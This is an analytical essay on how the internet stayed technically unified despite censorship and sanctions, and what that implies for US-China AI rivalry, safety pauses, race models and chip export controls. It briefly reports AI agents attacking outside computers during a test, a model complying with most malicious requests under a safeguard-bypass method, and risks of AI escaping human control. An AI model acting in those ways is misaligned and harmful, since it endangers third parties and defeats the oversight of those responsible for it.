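Rival states kept sharing the internet after they stopped trusting one another, whereas Cold War embargoes and treaties kept a technology from a rival or set limits on it. Chinese censors keep much of the foreign web from Chinese users, and Russian officials have practised disconnecting their country from the global internet. But an email from Boston reaches Shanghai or Moscow through a single worldwide system of names and addresses, and no dominant coalition forces China or Russia to use that system.

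### The layers of the internet

When a reader in Berlin opens a Chinese newspaper's website, their computer first looks up the site's name in the domain name system, a directory that turns names into numerical addresses. The top of the directory is a short file called the root zone, which lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com, .cn or .ru. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the root zone.

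The computer then labels each packet of data with the numerical address and sends it. Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and routers use it to pass the packet along. Five regional registries hand out the addresses. The one for Europe, Russia and the Middle East is RIPE NCC in Amsterdam. Addressing and routing sit above the physical links, which between continents are mostly undersea cables, and below the applications and content that users see.

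A government can interfere with one of these layers and leave the rest alone. The physical links have divided to some extent, though much less than content has. In 2020 Google and Facebook dropped the Hong Kong branch of a new Pacific cable after American security officials objected, and in March 2022 two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, began withdrawing from Russia. Neither move cut anybody off, because routers send packets another way when a link disappears.

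### China's Great Firewall

Since 1996, Chinese law has required networks to connect to the outside world through state-approved gateways, so censors have only a few places to monitor. Most of the filtering equipment is at three exchanges, in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

China's firewall blocks sites using methods that work only because Chinese computers use the same protocols as everyone else's. When someone in China looks up a blocked site, the firewall sends back a forged answer with a wrong address, which arrives before the real one. If the user already has the right address, the firewall can discard packets sent to it. It can also read the site's name, which is usually unencrypted, in the opening message of a connection and send both computers a forged instruction to close the connection. Some users try to hide their traffic with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection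 to a server abroad. The firewall looks for suspicious patterns, contacts the suspected server itself, and blocks it if it responds like a VPN.

The firewall lets some banned material through, and in 2007 the computer scientist Jedidiah Crandall and colleagues argued that it worked mainly by encouraging people to censor themselves. Even so, its commercial effect has been large. Google closed its mainland search engine in 2010, and Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba expanded in a market that now has more than a billion users. Protection from foreign competition only partly explains their success, since Alibaba had already beaten eBay in China while eBay was free to compete. But the separation is now nearly complete. The Asia Society estimated in 2026 that the top five Chinese apps had a thousand times the traffic in China of the top five foreign ones.

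A separate industry can also limit how far accidents spread. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed millions of Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. China escaped most of the damage because few of its companies used the product.

### Russia's Sovereign Internet Law

Russia tried to add similar controls to a network that had developed without them and had thousands of operators and many links abroad. A 2019 law required operators to install filtering equipment controlled by the state and provided for a national copy of the domain name system. It also let the regulator, Roskomnadzor, take over routing in an emergency. Officials said the aim was to keep the Russian internet running if foreigners cut it off.

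Russia's equipment for slowing and blocking websites was crude at first. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, slowed Twitter by targeting addresses containing "t.co", Twitter's link shortener, which also slowed reddit.com and microsoft.com. The government's controls later improved. It briefly tested disconnecting from the global internet in July 2023, and in December 2024 it cut off Chechnya for a whole day, even for people using VPNs. In 2025 it began shutting off mobile internet in many regions, citing Ukrainian drones, and later allowed access to a list of approved services during the shutdowns.

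These tests showed that Russia can cut a region off from foreign sites, but they were too short and too local to show that the country could manage without the global internet for long. Russia has not tried to do so, and it still uses the common root zone and IP addresses from RIPE NCC.

### Who controls the names

For years after 1998, ICANN managed the internet's naming system under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the root zone. In principle, the United States could have deleted a rival's country domain. It is not known to have tried, but Russia, China and many developing countries disliked depending on its restraint.

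In December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, met in Dubai to revise its 1988 treaty on telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a draft that would have given governments a right to manage internet names and addresses, then withdrew it. The final treaty had only vague articles on spam and network security, with a non-binding resolution on the internet attached. The United States objected even to this weaker text. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed and 55 did not, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and the members of the European Union. Despite its majority support, the treaty made almost no difference to the naming system, because its signatories controlled neither ICANN nor most of the large network operators.

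Foreign distrust of American oversight of ICANN grew after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up this role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Four American states sued to stop the transfer and failed, and the department's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016. Companies, engineers and civil society groups now share the supervision of ICANN with governments, whose role is mostly advisory.

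The internet's shared systems faced a hard test in 2022. Four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, help cancel the certificates browsers use to check that sites on those domains are genuine, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He also planned to ask RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' IP addresses.

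ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, as saying that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting alone would permanently damage trust in the system. In *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, a message to ICANN's community leaders, Olive (2022) explained that for country domains, ICANN mainly validates requests that come from within that country. RIPE NCC also held that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication.

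### Why names and addresses stayed common

When a country leaves a network, its users lose more than users elsewhere. Suppose, for simplicity, that all internet users are equally valuable as contacts. If a country with a share *s* of the world's users leaves, each of its users loses a fraction 1 − *s* of their possible contacts, while each user elsewhere loses only *s*. Russia has about 2% of the world's users, so each Russian user would lose about 98% of their possible contacts and each user elsewhere about 2%. For China, with roughly a fifth of the world's users, the figures are about 80% and 20%.

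The assumption is too strong, because most people mainly use sites in their own language. That is why China could block so much with so little disruption. But its exporters, banks and universities need some foreign connections, and filtering lets the government keep those while blocking the ones it dislikes. With a separate naming system, China would lose many useful connections and gain little extra control.

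The common system therefore depends very little on the five conditions. Coverage is nearly universal because networks benefit from joining. Nobody has to inspect for compliance or punish violators, because a network that uses conflicting addresses soon stops working properly with the others. The root zone is a chokepoint of sorts, but it stays shared because its operators don't use it as a weapon. If ICANN had deleted .ru, Russia would probably have switched to its national copy, and other governments would have had good reason to prepare copies of their own.

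The operators' distance from state policy is the weaker of the two supports. ICANN refused Ukraine's request, but Ukraine had no power over it. ICANN is a California corporation, and nobody has tested what it would do if the American government ordered it to cut off an enemy. In 2022 that government wanted Russia to stay connected, and it exempted most internet communications from its sanctions.

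Organisations closer to governments or to commerce behaved differently that spring. The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations, a body of national regulators, suspended Russia and Belarus in March 2022, with 34 responses in favour and one abstention, according to ICQ Podcast's *Russia and Belarus Suspended from CEPT membership*. Several Western companies stopped issuing security certificates to sanctioned Russian sites. Russia set up its own certificate authority, which the main Western browsers do not trust, so this small part of the internet's infrastructure did split.

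### Were borders always possible?

In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that governments could control the internet, contrary to what many early users had thought. Even when a website is abroad, a state can coerce anything within its own territory, including network operators, banks, search engines and local offices. One of their main examples is a 2000 case in which a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo called this technically impossible, but experts told the court that it could identify about 70% of French users from their IP addresses, and about 90% if it also asked users their nationality. Yahoo soon banned most such items from its auctions. Goldsmith and Wu added that borders are often desirable because people in different countries want different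 laws. They also foresaw a technological cold war between American, European and Chinese versions of the internet.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, called their triumphalism premature. In *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017) he argued that what people call fragmentation is usually governments' efforts to make the network fit their jurisdictions, and that the benefits of compatibility have kept the technical system unified. Events since then support both sides, because they mostly describe different layers of the internet. Goldsmith and Wu were right that states could impose borders on content and companies, and those borders have hardened since 2006. But the networks behind them still use common protocols, even in China.

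For AI, the argument about borders suggests that a government does not need to dominate the world to regulate developers whose staff, data centres and customers are in its territory. Mueller's argument is less encouraging, because a common system survives without a dominant power if its members would lose a lot by leaving, and many AI safety measures can be dropped with little loss.

### FIRST and the limits of technical cooperation

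The closest precedent for safety cooperation across blocs is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. Its members are the teams, often called CERTs, that respond when attackers break into company and government computers. It began around 1990, after teams fighting a worm in computers at NASA and the US Department of Energy struggled to coordinate. Members warn one another about attacks and share samples of malicious software. FIRST also maintains a widely used scale for the severity of software flaws and a colour code for how widely a recipient may share a warning. It had 492 teams in 92 countries in 2019, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, and has more than 800 today.

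In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. FIRST, a charity based in the United States, took legal advice and suspended Huawei that September. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) attributed the decision to uncertainty about whether the information members exchanged counted as a restricted export. Huawei lost access to FIRST's discussion groups and to an automated platform for sharing information on malware. FierceTelecom notes that the suspension could have made it harder for Huawei to fix flaws in its own products. Its customers included rural American phone companies, so the rule may have made some Americans slightly less safe.

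A similar dispute ended differently in June of that year, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body, lifted its ban on Huawei employees reviewing papers for its journals. The US government had clarified that export controls did not apply to the IEEE's publishing (see the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*). Open publications were easier to share across the divide than confidential warnings, which are often the more urgent safety information.

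FIRST went further in March 2022 and suspended its Russian members. Kaspersky ICS CERT complained in *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) that the decision undermined the trust between experts that security work depends on. CovertAction Magazine, an outlet hostile to American foreign policy, reports that FIRST also excluded Belarusian teams. TF-CSIRT, the European directory of response teams, lists the accreditation of Russia's RU-CERT as suspended, in an entry dated four days after the invasion. RU-CERT handles security incidents under .ru and .su, so foreign teams cut formal ties with a team that helps protect Russian domain names, although those names stayed in the shared domain name system.

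Private companies pulled back too. HackerOne, an American platform that pays researchers for reporting software flaws, closed Kaspersky's programme and froze its funds, according to Vumetric's *HackerOne kicks Kaspersky’s bug bounty program off its platform* (2022). Some contact between governments continued into 2022. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts Russia and the United States among those that cooperated against cybercrime that year. But the best-known case, Russia's arrest of members of the REvil ransomware gang at American request, came in January, before the invasion.

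FIRST stayed together by excluding some of the members on the other side of the conflict. Emergency teams have to trust whoever receives their warnings, because a description of an unrepaired flaw also shows how to exploit it. Each remaining member lost only what Russian teams would have contributed, which was much less visible than losing access to Russian websites.

### Which parts of AI reward staying connected

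Of the parts of AI, software tools most resemble the internet's protocols. Much AI research uses PyTorch, a free toolkit that began at Meta, and developers who use it can run one another's code. In 2023 Huawei joined the foundation that oversees PyTorch, because customers are more likely to buy its chips if their existing programs run on them. AI has also repeated the internet's pattern of shared formats and separate services. Hugging Face, the American platform for sharing AI models, has been inaccessible from mainland China since 2023, yet Chinese companies publish their models there to win foreign users. American export controls on chips discourage this sharing, because they give China a reason to build a complete set of tools that it controls.

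Test formats could stay common for the same reason. If developers in two blocs record results the same way, customers and researchers can compare their models, and a developer that uses a private format gives up that comparison. A common format also leaves each government free to decide which score is good enough, so national AI evaluation institutes can cooperate on methods without agreeing on policy. The test questions are harder to share, because a developer that has them can train its model to pass, and tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information.

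A flaw in a widely used software tool threatens both blocs, which gives each a reason to tell the other, but either could also keep it secret to use as a weapon. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a small program used inside much of the world's software, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The Chinese industry ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. An AI developer that learned a powerful model could defeat a common safeguard would be in much the same position. Its warning would probably spread furthest if it could publish openly after a fix was ready, but some flaws in AI models have no quick fix.

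Training runs gain almost nothing from a rival's participation. A network that invents its own addresses cuts itself off from the rest of the internet, but a Chinese company that trains a model outside an American safety regime still gets a working model. The breach is also not automatically visible to the other side, because a secret training run doesn't cause any of its connections to fail.

Safety rules are in an even weaker position, because a developer that delays a release for testing bears the losses from the delay, while other countries share the benefit. A country with a large market can press companies that want to sell there to follow its rules, as France did with Yahoo, but it lacks that leverage over a developer that doesn't need its customers.

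## Keeping one coalition ahead to buy time for safety work

Some proposals aim to keep a group of democracies, led by the United States, so far ahead in AI that they can slow down for safety work at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. The strategy depends mainly on that lead and initially requires nothing from China.

### The entente and the healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for keeping one coalition ahead in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and, within months, improve themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Developers might then have to delay for about six months to make sure they could control the result, or move much of their computing power to safety research. Aschenbrenner thinks a coalition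 with a "healthy lead" of about two years could do that, but one with a two-month lead would race ahead for fear of China.

Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies that October in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to the passage quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply by the physicist Max Tegmark, the coalition would scale up AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits to every country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually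 do better by taking the same deal than by competing.

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as proof that a leader can get others to accept such a deal, but the record is less encouraging than he suggests. The Soviet Union did not agree to the Baruch Plan even though only the United States had the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on agreement between two rival superpowers. Even if a coalition gained a lead and used it well for safety work, its main rival could still refuse the deal.

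In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei calls for coalition members to share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and admit any country that meets the coalition's standards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and curbing distillation. It argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures before a release, and governments would hesitate to require them. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition.

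### How much time a lead buys

Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and stops for T months. The rival carries on at a relative speed r, where r = 1 means that it advances as fast as the leader normally does. When the leader restarts, its lead is

L − rT

If the leading coalition takes Aschenbrenner's six-month delay while a rival continues at full speed, a 24-month lead shrinks to 18 months, and a seven-month lead, the recent average, shrinks to one. If the lead is four months, the low end of current estimates, the rival finishes two months ahead.

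The least certain number is r. It has been close to 1 in recent years, but it would fall during an American stop if much of China's progress comes from American models. If r fell to 0.5, the same six-month stop would shrink a seven-month lead to four months, or a four-month lead to one month. The blog post *America First* discusses whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model, and the answer depends mostly on r.

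*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If the United States had a seven-month lead and stopped for a year, it would stay ahead only if r, the months of lead lost per month of pause, were below about 0.58. For a two-year pause, r would have to be below 0.29.

Amodei, however, proposes a slowdown, not a complete stop. If the leader continues at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, its lead after T months is L − (r − s)T, so it loses no ground as long as it moves at least as fast as the rival. Against a rival with r = 0.5, American companies could work at half speed for two years, reach each new capability up to a year later than planned, and keep their whole lead. Against a rival with r = 1, the same slowdown would shrink the lead by 12 months, which is more than the United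 States has. Amodei accepts this limit and would have the United States slow down only to the extent that China could not catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

A lead in months can also be expressed as a gap in capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. Seven months is 1.9 doublings, so a rival seven months behind a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about seven hours. A rival four months behind would have about 12 hours, and one 24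 months behind would have about 16 minutes.

These conversions assume that Chinese models follow the same curve as American ones, only later, and that the doubling time stayed constant throughout the lag. They also assume that a month of lag on Epoch's index, the source of the seven-month figure, equals a month of lag on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. The 24-month figure is the least reliable because it extends a recent trend over two years.

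The formula assumes the leader is one actor, but the American lead is divided among companies that compete with each other. An American company that pauses for six months may stay ahead of China but fall well behind another American company. Amodei's plan therefore includes common limits for AI companies in democracies. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

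### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

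A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 don't know any team's capability, even their own, they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the team gains *s*ε/2. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Since *s* cannot be more than 1, the gain never exceeds this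 reduction, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that the stronger one is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level *s* is greater than Δ, the weaker team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It will do so, because with *e* = 1 it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore can't set its safety above Δ without being overtaken. Averaged over all the possible leads, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

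In the intermediate case, where each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful, and the chance of disaster is one in three. The paper's formulas give the following risks for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
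| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as either. AI developers today are closer to knowing every team's capability, since anyone can compare released models on public benchmarks.

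The model supports the healthy-lead strategy up to a point, because the leader's safety rises with its lead. But the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1, so enmity matters as much as the lead. For example, a coalition with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.8. If it widens the lead to 0.6 by measures that raise enmity to 1, its safety level falls to 0.6. Export controls and talk of military superiority could plausibly have both effects.

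The model leaves out agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues mention as a way to escape the race. Knowing whether a rival is keeping a safety promise could reduce the danger even where knowing its capability increases it. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, disputes that. 凤凰网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) reports his view that trading some performance for reliability is good business, and that companies worried about their models are free to slow down on their own.

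### Whether a large lead is safe to hold

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises of the argument for racing and try to show that they count against it. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before it was finished. If American security was poor, China could instead steal the work and erase the lead.

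China might hold off on attacking if it thought it could still win the race. It would think so only if the race were close, and in a close race the leader has no time to spare for safety. A lead long enough for safety work may therefore be long enough to provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

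Aschenbrenner sees this danger too, and it is one reason he would offer China a deal before the race ends. But China would have to believe that a country about to gain complete military dominance would keep a promise not to interfere. In the 1990s, the United States could not convince Iraq that it would keep a similar promise.

A defender of the entente can also reject the premise that AI will give one side a sudden, decisive advantage. Anthropic describes a contest with no finish line. If AI changes military power gradually, a rival has less reason to strike. The leader also has less reason to hurry, because other states could keep up through their own projects, as Katzke and Futerman point out.

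They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so a state should hold back if *p* is above 1/9.

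The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back before holding back itself. Above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the survival of the free world is at stake, would presumably put it above 10. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they expect the winner of a race to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead states towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

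Aschenbrenner thinks that any agreement reached during a close race would collapse. The arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret crash programme could give one side that lead. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That now looks doubtful, because the strongest models of 2026 are commercial products and help to build their successors.

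Tegmark's objection in *The Hopium Wars* is more basic. He expects developers to build AI that matches humans at essentially every cognitive task before anyone knows how to control it. The winner would then lose control along with everyone else, so he calls the contest a "suicide race". He proposes that each country set its own safety standards and allow only AI that its makers can control. Developers of more general systems would have to prove their safety quantitatively, as makers of jet engines do. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

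Tegmark's plan can start without a dominant coalition, but it needs both governments to share his pessimism about controlling AI. A government that thought its own developers could manage the risk would have little reason to ban their best work. One reader of his essay replied that the dispute depends on whether loss of control is a worse danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The more likely AI is to escape control, the less it matters who builds it first.

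Some critics also think arguing for a race helps cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. When American officials say they must win, they give Chinese officials a reason to speed up, which then seems to prove the Americans right.

### One power or several

Having fewer developers is safer in the race model, and also as a matter of simple probability. If each developer of a dangerous system had an independent 5% chance of losing control of it, the chance of at least one failure would be 5% with one developer and about 23% with five. The chance would be higher still if the added developers were less careful. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared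 with 8% for American models.

The argument for having several powers is that nobody could overrule a single dominant one. According to Katzke and Futerman, a system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a coup much easier. A race adds to the danger because it pushes the work into secrecy and leaves the public little time to object. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but questions the assumption that the United States would remain in control of something so powerful.

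Amodei shares part of this worry and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. He wants court and legislative oversight of autonomous weapons, a ban on their domestic use, and more independent oversight of AI companies. These checks would probably help, but Congress and the courts would have to establish them in the same few years when the coalition was trying to move fastest.

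Those outside the coalition would still have no say. In reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale he describes call for governance beyond one coalition. It proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

Whether one dominant coalition or two rival powers would be safer depends on the danger. Fewer and more careful developers are better if the danger is an accident that would spread worldwide, and a second power gives little protection against that. A second power can check abuse of power, but mostly for other countries, since Chinese AI would do little to protect Americans from their own government. An alliance of sovereign states could in principle be careful and also have members that check each other's power. But a few American companies under one government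 hold today's lead, and the allies who supply their chips and machines have no formal say in how those companies use it.

### What leaders have done with their leads

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic, the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This use of the lead slowed no one down, and it let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable model, though such a head start lasts only until another developer catches up.

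Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers during a test. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access, much like employees have, to check its safety practices.

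On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and alignment work, and moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and asked Congress for AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

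If every American developer stopped all progress for six weeks while China continued at full speed, the US lead over China would shrink by about six weeks. Anthropic's delay alone reduces that lead much less, because OpenAI and Google can continue. Its main effect is that Anthropic loses ground to those two companies.

The US government has put more effort into keeping the lead, chiefly through export controls, than into using it to make time for safety work. In September 凤凰网 reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had agreed that AI needed some slowing or oversight. President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A government that takes this view will keep trying to extend its lead, however long it gets, so the time for safety work will depend on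 how much of that lead companies voluntarily give up.

Amodei rejects a pause by the United States alone. On 6 December he wrote that a global pause was worth trying for but that the chance of China joining was "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought it more realistic for democracies to slow down while constraining China through security and export measures, and for China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

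## Export controls on AI chips

The United States tries to stay ahead of China in AI mainly by limiting China's supply of advanced chips. These chips are the strongest chokepoint in AI because very few factories can make them, and a rival cannot copy them as it can an algorithm.

### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia and its American competitor AMD design most AI chips, using specialised software, most of it also from American companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest layers. Each processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory.

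| Step | Main suppliers | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older ASML machines, a domestic machine of the older type on trial, an EUV prototype |
| Other chipmaking equipment | American and Japanese companies | Several growing suppliers |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC and factories linked to Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Early production |
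| Design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon and others |

The United States restricts sales by foreign suppliers through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for some goods made abroad with American tools or software. The rule covers practically every advanced chip TSMC makes. For chipmaking machines, the United States has relied more on persuading other governments. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how Washington has worked since 2022, particularly with the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict what China can buy. The arrangement resembles CoCom, which coordinated the Cold War embargo, but it has no common control list and no member can veto a sale.

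### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export rule on AI chips. It restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and certain goods meant for Chinese supercomputers. The rule applied to a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

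A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the test of connection speed. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list. In January 2025 it focused on the factories that make chips, after TSMC found that an intermediary had used TSMC to make processors for Huawei. As a result, chipmakers must presume that an advanced logic chip needs a licence unless they can show otherwise in one of a few approved ways (BIS, 2026).

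The AI Diffusion Rule, also of January 2025, would have gone much further by governing chip sales to the whole world. It let 18 allies and partners buy freely, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and continued to shut out countries under an arms embargo. Most other countries could each import about 790 million units of computing performance through 2027, equivalent to some 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, plus any chips that went to approved data centre operators. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) compares this to wartime rationing. The rule also placed controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models, as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains.

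The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American policy to treating the world as unipolar. It would have given Washington some say over every large AI data centre outside China's reach, and therefore the coverage that a global safety rule would need. But its quotas applied to friendly countries, including Israel, India, Switzerland and Poland, and those countries and the chip industry objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

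### Licensed sales to China

The administration then loosened some controls on China itself. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July. In January 2026 it also loosened controls on more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS (2026) replaced its presumption that it would refuse licences for these chips with case-by-case review, provided that sellers met conditions on testing, customer checks and volume.

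The volume condition limits China to half as many of each chip as American customers have bought. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total. If 85% of them went to American buyers, China could buy up to 850,000. The US government approved Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as buyers, and added the telecoms company ZTE in July (Ferreira, 2026, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*). China still could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

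### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent access to chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese customer in Shanghai could therefore legally use a chip in Malaysia, even if shipping that chip to Shanghai was a crime.

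Companies used this freedom on a large scale. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, worked remotely with about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained language models in other Southeast Asian data centres, according to reporting cited by Carnegie Endowment (2026). *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a contract between a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore and the British company Nscale for chips in Norway. The subsidiary accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

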